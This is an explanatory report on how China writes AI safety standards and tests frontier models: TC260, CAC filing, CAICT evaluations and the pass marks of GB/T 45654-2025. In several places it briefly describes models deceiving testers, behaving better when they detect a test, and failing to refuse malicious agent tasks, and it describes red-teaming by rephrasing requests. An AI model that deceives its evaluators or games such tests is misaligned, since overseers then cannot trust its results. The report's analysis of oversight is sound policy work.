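# Chinese standards and testing for frontier AI safety

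## The bodies that write standards and test models in China

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It can write software and find flaws in it, answer specialist questions in biology or chemistry, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from these models, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, distinguish frontier risk from more immediate concerns, such as biased outputs and privacy breaches, which take up much of the work of some governments' AI safety institutes.

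In China, several regulators, a standards committee, a few state-backed research institutes and the developers share the job of assessing frontier AI models. None of them has both specialist knowledge of frontier risk and the authority to act on it across the government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Washington.

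The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a single document may treat hacking, illegal content and loss of control together. Tests also mix these topics. FlagEval is a testing platform run by the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2024 its "safety and values" category covered both help with cyberattacks and content "harmful to the national image", according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from that year of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes.

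### What a test can measure

Much model testing relies on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The same question can serve different purposes, depending on how the tester sets it up.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Singer and colleagues report that some Chinese institutes test whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. To measure this properly, the tester has to get past the model's trained refusals, because otherwise a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer.

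A propensity test measures what a model tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model a task it cannot finish honestly and see whether it admits failure or fakes a result. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research and testing institute under the industry ministry, added deception to its list of things to test for, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. Such tests can give misleading results because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

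A test of safeguards measures whether the protections work. The developer may have trained the model itself to refuse harmful requests, or the provider may run a guardrail, which is a filter or monitor around the model. The tester asks the chemistry question again, perhaps framed as a scene from a novel, and counts how often a useful answer gets through. Red-teaming means attacking a system in this way to find its flaws. CAICT's first results for 2026 partly concern safeguards. They cover AI agents that run on the user's own device. An AI agent uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Concordia AI reports that the agents seldom produced harmful content, but that many still could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

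A developer's options after a bad result depend on the type of test. More training or a stricter filter may repair a weak safeguard, but the underlying capability usually remains. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's safeguards. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful open-weight models.

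### Who answers to whom

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct power over a release. It must review a generative AI service before a company can offer it to the public, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judges that the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds. The CAC sits under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society, so AI regulation and the control of information share a senior official.

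Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI regulation. Two attendees of the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai disagreed about whether this is changing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Graylin thought that regulators still care mainly about content and information security, while Paul Triolo thought that attention to loss of control and weapons risks had begun to grow. Both could be right if safety researchers have moved faster than regulators, and Graylin found more interest in loss of control at safety institutions than at companies.

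The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry. It can propose mandatory national standards and write standards for its own sector, according to *Who is who in the Chinese standardization* by SESEC, the office of a European standards expert posted to China. CAICT belongs to MIIT and has run third-party AI tests since 2018. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include private companies and universities. The alliance collects good practice and helps bring companies into CAICT's testing. Neither CAICT nor the alliance is a regulator, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies have a commercial reason to take part, since they can show customers a good score.

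The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees all national standards, from fire safety to toys. Since 2018 it has been part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, though it keeps its old name in public. SAC's technical committees draft the standards, and TC260, the cybersecurity committee, writes most Chinese AI safety standards.

TC260 therefore has two superiors. It is formally a SAC committee, but the CAC guides its work, and Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the CAC. For AI, their description is probably more useful, because SAC supplies the procedure and the standard's number, while the CAC has more say in what the committee works on. AI is only one part of that work. When nine of TC260's working groups met in Zhuhai in spring 2026, cryptography, authentication, communication security and data security all had their own groups, according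 to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

The AI safety group, WG9, was then less than two weeks old. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT (the national computer emergency response team, under the CAC), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. Several of these institutions can test models but cannot order a company to do anything. Through WG9, their staff help write standards that regulators may later apply, and this may be the main way China's technical testers influence companies.

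Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute that trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. Triolo considers it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country, partly because developers of frontier-scale models learn things about them that outsiders cannot. Developing models also gives the lab a conflict of interest, since it would be judging its competitors' products. He also found little public evidence that it has any legal authority to demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

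The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025 and led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on defining frontier risks and has produced a benchmark for them. Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing frontier risk with Shanghai AI Laboratory and runs its own platform for testing models. Its newsletter is a main English-language source on Chinese standards and testing for frontier AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutes that mostly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. None of these three organizations has regulatory power.

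Chinese model developers include the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. Graylin reports that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Some companies also help shape the rules. TC260 thanks companies including Alibaba and Huawei for contributing to its main document on AI risk.

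Much of this system is new. TC260 dates to April 2002, when its name referred to information security, according to the *Cyber Policy Portal Database* kept by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The committee issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* discussed version 3.0 in September 2026. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the Shanghai conference, which DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies as his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. The commentary cautions that the speech left unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the sense that Western researchers do.

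### Mandatory standards, recommended standards and guidance

Chinese national standards are coded GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended. Under Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. Standards that ministries write for their own industries are all recommended. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022) sets out a fixed series of stages for national standards, from project proposal through drafting, public comment and technical review to approval.

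Most Chinese AI standards are recommended rather than mandatory. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, lists four national standards as central for generative AI services, all in effect since 2025. Only one of them, GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory. TC260 also handled a standard on the safety of training data, which the state finalised in April 2025. The draft, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, was posted on TC260's website under the names of the market regulator and SAC, an example of how a committee's text becomes a state document.

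The label "recommended" can mislead foreign readers. The U.S. Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* warns exporters that a voluntary standard becomes effectively mandatory once a law or regulation refers to it. An AI company therefore cannot tell from the letter T on a standard's cover whether officials will review its service against that standard.

TC260 technical documents rank below both codes. They are guidance that the committee issues itself, without the full procedure for a national standard. One is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. Another is TC260-005, a practice guide from May 2026 that gives companies general advice on the ethical and safe use of AI. The guide draws together existing law and common industry practice, with smaller firms especially in mind, and creates no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes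 Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026). TC260 also publishes research reports. The preface to *6G网络内生及边界安全技术与标准化研究* (Qiu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a report on mobile networks, describes the series as technical reference for people who write and revise national standards.

These papers are not binding, but TC260 has quickly followed them with work on formal standards. Four months after the first framework, it published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks, according to Sheehan and Singer, who expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. TC260 can also drop content when it turns guidance into a national standard. In February 2024 it issued technical guidance on testing generative AI that encouraged companies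 to think about long-term risks such as deception. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that the draft national standard based on this guidance no longer contained that language.

### From training to release

Suppose a Chinese company is training a large model that it plans to release first as a public chatbot and then as an open-weight download.

During training, only the company's own staff are in a position to test the model. They can compare successive versions and try the model with its refusals removed, which outsiders often cannot do. How much of this testing they do depends largely on the company. Several of Graylin's contacts said that developers short of computing power are more likely to skimp on safety, but they were also arguing against American chip controls, which gave them a reason to say so.

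Once a company has finished a model, it can voluntarily have outsiders test it. It can register for CAICT's tests and receive a certificate. CAICT reports most of its results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a poor result need not harm the company much. The company could also have Shanghai AI Laboratory or a private testing firm evaluate the model.

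The company must file the service with the CAC, together with a safety assessment, before opening the chatbot to the public. This compulsory filing is the only test on this path that lets an official stop the chatbot before release. The CAC works with technical bodies such as CNCERT, and Asia Society regards the filing system as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI in China.

Releasing the weights is a separate decision, and a company may decide it differently. In August 2026 Zhipu said that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu temporarily withheld the weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

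Once the chatbot is running, many more people can test it. Concordia AI can add it to its monitoring platform, Shanghai AI Laboratory can run it through OpenCompass, and hackers may try to break it in a government-run red-teaming contest. Foreign testers such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, can also test it. If the company has published the weights, all of them can examine the model on their own machines without asking permission. A bad result can still lead the company to change the chatbot, but the company cannot recall copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

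## How a safety standard is drafted, approved and enforced

In September 2025, TC260 called for help with a standard on grading AI risks, which led to a public draft about ten months later, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). The standard still had to be reviewed, approved and published.

### From proposal to publication

Who may propose a standard depends on whether it will be mandatory. Government departments propose mandatory standards and organise their drafting, public comment and technical review, under the market regulator's 2020 rules (国家市场监督管理总局, *强制性国家标准管理办法*).

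Other organisations can propose recommended standards. A sister committee for data standards, 全国数据标准化技术委员会 (2025), has published its procedure, and TC260's is probably similar, though the details may differ. Any organisation with legal personality in China may apply, but at least three members of the committee have to apply together. The secretariat collects applications in the first and third quarters. Applicants must submit a fairly mature draft with the form, so they have a head start over organisations that join later. An organisation that missed its deadline on an earlier national standard cannot normally apply for a new one.

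TC260's working groups discuss proposals at "standards weeks". In Zhuhai in spring 2026, the data security group had 14 new proposals to consider, according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). Two of them, from different organisations, had the same title, on labelling network data, so the group had to pick one or merge them. Proposals on AI should also fit the official plan for the field, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT wrote with the CAC, SAC and the state economic planner.

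A project becomes official when SAC enters it in the national plan with a code, a deadline and a list of drafting organisations. A June 2025 batch (国家标准化管理委员会, 2025) contained 256 recommended standards from every field, including fire tests for paper. The AI grading project's code begins with 2026, so TC260 was apparently recruiting drafters before SAC formally approved it.

TC260's rules for drafters give a good idea of how drafting works, though they may have changed since SESEC (2019) published them in English. One organisation leads the drafting. It has 30 days to post a call for participants, who must belong to a TC260 working group, and then holds a drafting meeting at least every two months. It circulates the text a week before each meeting, and participants send comments at least three days before the meeting. An organisation whose delegates miss two meetings in a row loses its place.

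The draft then goes out for public comment. TC260 released seven drafts on 26 August 2026 and accepted comments for 60 days, until 25 October, according to USITO (2026), which represents American technology companies in Beijing. Under the 2019 rules, the drafters also have to try out the standard after calling for comments and report to the secretariat on whether it works in practice.

The full technical committee then votes on the draft. The market regulator's rules require at least three quarters of the members to vote. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the voters approve and no more than a quarter object. SAC then approves and publishes recommended standards. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves mandatory standards or authorises another body to do so.

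The 2021 national standardisation outline set a target that, by 2025, national standards should take under 18 months on average to develop. TC260's speed varies. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists 84 unfinished projects, with 28 at the drafting stage, 13 out for comment, 7 under review and 36 awaiting approval. Fifteen projects that entered the plan in early 2025 had all reached the approval stage, so the committee can reach that stage in little more than a year. But a standard on the supply chain of critical infrastructure, whose project code dates from 2019, was still under review.

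AI standards have moved fairly quickly. The generative AI safety standard GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of TC260's February 2024 guidance. It became a national standard in April 2025 and took effect that November, about 20 months after the guidance.

### The shorter route

TC260's technical documents are not included in SAC's plan or submitted to SAC for approval. The committee's secretariat organises the writing, as it did for the report on 6G networks by Qiu and colleagues. China Mobile, the equipment maker ZTE, CAICT and CNCERT provided technical support for that report. The secretariat released it at the Zhuhai meeting with four other technical reports, including one on AI agents.

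Such a document can matter before any national standard exists. In November 2025, the CAC proposed a security label for internet-connected products, starting with consumer cameras. In March 2026, TC260's secretariat issued a draft practice guide as the basis for testing the cameras, SESEC reports. Within weeks, a working group was considering a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard. A camera is much easier to test than a frontier model, but the CAC could use the same sequence for AI, starting with a scheme, then a quick guide to test against, and later a formal standard.

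### The AI safety working group

TC260 announced its AI safety group, WG9, on 20 March 2026, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Before that, AI had no working group of its own in the committee. WG9's tasks are to survey existing AI safety standards, propose a system of standards for the field, and write those standards. Organisations such as companies, universities and research institutes may join if they have legal personality in China and work in the field, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026).

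By the Zhuhai meeting, the group had 89 members, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. A foreign developer without a Chinese legal entity cannot join.

At that first meeting, WG9 discussed eight new proposals and five standards already in development. Their subjects included government use of large models, AI services that write code, the protection of minors and the detection of AI-generated content. None of the titles mentions biological or chemical weapons or loss of control, although the proposed standard on AI agents covers human intervention and emergency shutdown.

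The second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, was much larger. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The number of organisations was more than twice WG9's membership in early April, so either the membership had grown very fast or many of those present were guests.

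Organisations that will later have to follow the rules do much of the drafting. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, leads the work on the mandatory standard for AI agents. Companies in this position can shape definitions, thresholds and test methods, and steer the text towards practices they already follow. Small firms may struggle to send an engineer to a meeting every two months.

Companies seem to have more say, though, over the technical content of a standard than over whether the state will have one. TC260's chair, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, and the CAC proposed the agent standard. Some participants objected to making that standard mandatory, arguing that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature and that early binding rules could hold back innovation. SAC still put the project on the national plan and named it in the title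 of the notice, 国家标准化管理委员会's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026).

### The mandatory labelling standard

GB 45438-2025 sets out how providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some marks are for people, such as a line of text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. Others are stored in the file for software to read, and record that the content is synthetic and which provider's service produced it. TC260 had issued a practice guide on labelling in August 2023. The mandatory standard took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as labelling measures from the CAC and three other government departments.

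The market regulator's 2020 rules require every mandatory standard to have a department that is responsible for enforcing it and can act against violations under an existing law, regulation or ministry rule. The labelling standard therefore supplies the technical detail, while the power to punish violations comes from one of these other legal sources.

The CAC used that power in 2026 to sanction several apps for labelling violations, including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also links that year's stricter enforcement to the labelling requirements. Jianying and Jimeng AI both belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers, which shows that the CAC will act against a major company over a technical requirement.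 Two examples are too few to show how often the CAC finds violations or how heavily it punishes them.

Labelling is also unusually easy to enforce. An inspector can generate a picture, look for the visible mark and open the file to check for the hidden one. A rule against models deceiving their operators would be far harder to check, because the inspector would first need a reliable test for deception.

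### How a recommended standard gains force

A company can bind itself to a recommended standard. Under the Standardization Law, companies disclose which standards they follow, and a company is liable in civil law if its product falls short of a standard it has disclosed.

The main pressure on AI companies to follow the safety standard comes from filing. GB/T 45654-2025 describes the safety test for public generative AI services, and officials can compare a company's safety assessment with it. A company that ignores the standard may never be fined for it, but its service may fail the filing review. The standard therefore has much more force over public chatbots than over models that companies use only internally.

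As well as citing existing standards, regulators sometimes have a new standard written alongside a regulation. The CAC published draft rules for human-like AI companions in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026. WG9 is writing a mandatory standard to accompany the rules, and its leaders expect approval in April 2027. On that schedule, companies will have the regulation a year before they have the full technical requirements. In the meantime, they may well turn to TC260's recommended standards for guidance.

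Buyers can also press suppliers to follow standards. One of WG9's proposals covers the security of large models in government, and a ministry could copy its requirements into a tender. Another draft sets out how to rate the maturity of an organisation's AI security. Certification bodies could build a scheme on it, and large customers could then ask suppliers for a minimum rating. Both texts were unfinished in spring 2026, so these effects are still only expected.

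Courts are the least certain route. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false AI output on 7 September 2026. The guidance applies existing laws, including the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. A judge deciding whether a provider took reasonable care could treat a recommended standard as evidence of normal industry practice. That would help companies that followed the standard and hurt those that did not, though the standard would remain voluntary.

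Although recommended standards are voluntary, lawyers often treat them as part of the law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes technical standards as the third layer of China's legal framework for AI, below legislation and administrative measures. Ignoring TC260's advice is also risky because the CAC has control over the committee.

The dispute over the agent standard is evidence that recommended standards are not binding in practice. If companies already had to obey them, they would have had little reason to object when the CAC wanted a mandatory standard, and the CAC would have had less reason to want one. The CAC may also have wanted it because a mandatory standard can bind device makers and others who never file a generative AI service. Even so, both sides acted as if it mattered whether the standard was mandatory. The sanctions against Jianying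 and Jimeng AI concerned labelling, where a mandatory standard applies. TC260 has also published more than 400 national standards, and regulators are unlikely to check companies against more than a fraction of them.

The claim that recommended standards bind developers in practice is strongest for GB/T 45654-2025, because officials can apply it before a launch the company badly wants. It is weak for standards that no official uses in a review. A recommended standard on testing for weapons knowledge or loss of control would bind developers in practice only if the CAC asked for the results when it reviewed their filings, or another authority did.

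### The Cybersecurity Law and the plan of November 2026

China has no general AI law, so regulators rely on older statutes. The most important one for standards is the Cybersecurity Law, under which network products and services must meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. An amended version, in force since 1 January 2026, contains the law's first article on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article sets no test for models and makes no recommended standard binding, but it gives regulators a clearer legal basis for asking TC260 to write more such standards.

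In early November 2026, news reports described a Chinese plan for safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of reporting by Bloomberg and others, attributes the plan to the state economic planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and to an official identified only as Wang. Wang also described laws on data, computing power and algorithms, regulation of important AI uses, ethical guidance and regular reviews to remove outdated rules. The plan is likely to cover companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The summary also links the plan to concern that AI could escape human control.

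NDRC officials had made similar but vaguer statements that summer. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the department for innovation and high technology, set out the commission's approach to AI for the next five years, which included faster legislation and keeping AI under human control, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). The specific risks listed were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks. Wang is a very common surname, so the November speaker may have been someone else. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up work on an AI law, as reported in IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

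The public record therefore consists of statements by NDRC officials, without a list of standards, a text or a timetable. If the plan does produce standards for the development stage, they would fill a gap, since filing happens only before public release. The NDRC can set this direction, but SAC would still have to enter the projects in its own plan, and a committee such as TC260 would have to write the standards. At the official target of 18 months, a standard that entered SAC's plan in November 2026 would come out around May 2028.

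## The safety test a service must pass before public release

China's filing rules come from the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other government departments issued in July 2023. According to the English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the rules cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). A company that offers its model to other firms' software through a programming interface (API) also counts as a provider.

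Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and file if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but regulators have applied it to many services. The number of services that had completed filing rose from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

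An app that directly calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, at a local CAC office. By the end of October, 955 apps and functions had registered. Every app already on the market must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

### What the provider submits

A company files its model with the provincial CAC office, which forwards the filing to the national CAC, according to the Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The company may also have to file its algorithm separately, which requires a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to make public.

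The main document in a model filing is the safety assessment. TC260-003, the guidance that TC260 issued in February 2024, describes the assessment report in detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The report marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and every "conforms" needs supporting evidence. If the service falls short, the provider explains why and how it plans to fix the problem, or shows that a different measure works equally well.

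Three people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking legality. One person may sign in two of these roles. The national standard that followed in 2025 leaves out these reporting rules, so the CAC's current forms may differ.

Some companies pay an agency to prepare the filing. For *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the writer posed as a customer and received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). The agency's fee is only part of the cost of compliance, because the customer still has to do the technical work.

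### Review and failure

As well as using the provider's report, the CAC had companies including ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models for government testing in 2024, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The models had to answer questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. Officials also examined the companies' safety processes and the data behind the models. One employee of a Hangzhou AI firm described a process that lasted for months and took repeated attempts.

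ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes compliance with TC260's standard as necessary but not sufficient for approval, so a company can meet the standard and still fail the government's review. The standard does not include the government's own questions or pass marks, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for the review.

Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence, as ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many AI firms now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned the process into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Sheehan's account fits the Hangzhou employee's experience better, at least for a company launching its own large model. Such a company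 is more likely to be delayed and have to try again than to be formally banned.

The CAC may take down a service that launches without a required filing, especially if it has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide written by lawyers. The Interim Measures refer to penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

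The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its July 2026 newsletter, *人工智能月刊*, that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, over six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by October. The total may include many kinds of violation, but it suggests that much of the market had escaped effective checks before release.

### What is exempt

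The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a frontier model, have it write the company's code and let employees experiment with it for months without filing anything. The measures also do not cover services offered only to users abroad.

The filing duty is less certain for open-weight models. The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention model weights, so a developer that only posts its weights for download appears to have no duty to file. If it also runs a public chatbot on the same model, it must file the chatbot. Another company that builds a public service on the weights must file that service itself. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultant's guide for foreign companies, advises that full filing also applies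 to models that a company has fine-tuned or deployed independently.

TC260-003 required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to use a model that had already been filed. This gave developers of open-weight models a commercial reason to file, because Chinese companies could not otherwise properly build on their work. The 2025 standard does not contain this requirement.

### Checks on training data

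The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers training data, the model and the protections around the service. It is a recommended standard, but its introduction states that it supports filing. The figures below come from the Chinese text and its English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Before collecting any data, the provider takes a random sample from each source, which may be a website, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. If more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples the data again and must not train on it if the sample exceeds the same 5% limit.

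The provider needs several sources for each language and each type of data. It may use foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the standard gives no ratio. It must also keep licences, contracts and collection records, respect websites' bans on automated copying, and get consent before training on personal information.

Next, the provider filters all the data using keywords, software classifiers or human checks. An assessor then checks the filtered data manually and with software. The manual check covers at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be clean. The software check covers at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated at least once a week.

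### The 31 risks and the question banks

An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography, and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets.
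- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The provider then builds three banks of test questions, which it must update at least monthly. The largest must have at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks in every language and medium the service supports. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the service's answers must contain none of the 31 risks, both when people judge them and when software does.

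The second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each risk in the first two groups. The third holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer. These questions cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

A refusal would usually count as a clean answer in the main test, so without the third bank, a developer could pass by making its model refuse anything related to politics. With the third bank, the model has to discuss Chinese history with most users while refusing the few questions that officials consider extreme.

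| Check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | 98% clean |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% clean |
| Model's answers, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | 90% clean |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
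| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main text of the standard requires the 90% mark. The refusal rates and test methods are in an appendix marked as reference material, so providers have some room to test differently.

The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any other processing. The standard also requires providers to screen what users type, employ people to monitor the service and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. The public may therefore see bad answers less often than testers do.

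The provider or its chosen agency also writes the questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and it does not require the final test to use different ones. A model could score well because it was trained on the same questions. The CAC's own questions are probably a useful check on this, if companies do not know them in advance.

### What a sample of 1,000 can detect

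Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large pool, and a service passes if it gives at least 900 clean answers. A service that would answer 92% of the whole pool cleanly will average about 920 clean answers, give or take about 9, and will pass about 99% of the time. One that would answer 88% cleanly will average about 880, give or take about 10, and will pass only about 3% of the time. The sample is therefore large enough to separate a service slightly above the 90% mark from one slightly below it.

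A test of 1,000 questions is far too small to detect rare failures reliably. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, the chance that none of the 1,000 questions triggers one is about 90% (0.9999^1,000). The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A service that handled ten million similar prompts a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

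Finding the failure would not change the result either, because one bad answer lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point and a service can give 100 bad answers and still pass. Every bad answer counts equally, whether it insults people from a particular province or explains how to make a nerve agent.

The 90% threshold also applies to all the risks together, with no minimum for each one. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on a particular risk, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail every question on three such risks, about 75 of the 1,000, and still pass if it did well on the rest. The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. A risk with 20 questions in a bank of 500 would supply about 12 of the 300 sampled, and a model could fail all 12 and still pass because the test allows 15 failures.

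A percentage pass mark makes sense for common, individually small harms, where the main aim is to reduce their number, but it is a poor fit for rare and severe ones. Testers have to search for those deliberately, using specialists who write the hardest questions they can and attackers who keep rephrasing a request until the model complies. A single failure by the model should then count as a serious finding. Testers also need to know what the model could do with its refusals removed, which GB/T 45654-2025 does not require them to test.

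### The missing passage on long-term risks

TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It called for caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and mentioned the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, no longer mentions deception by models, self-replication, self-modification, malware, or biological and chemical weapons. Advice on making a weapon might still count as a bad answer under the items on terrorism, national security or physical health, but providers don't have to include a test question about it.

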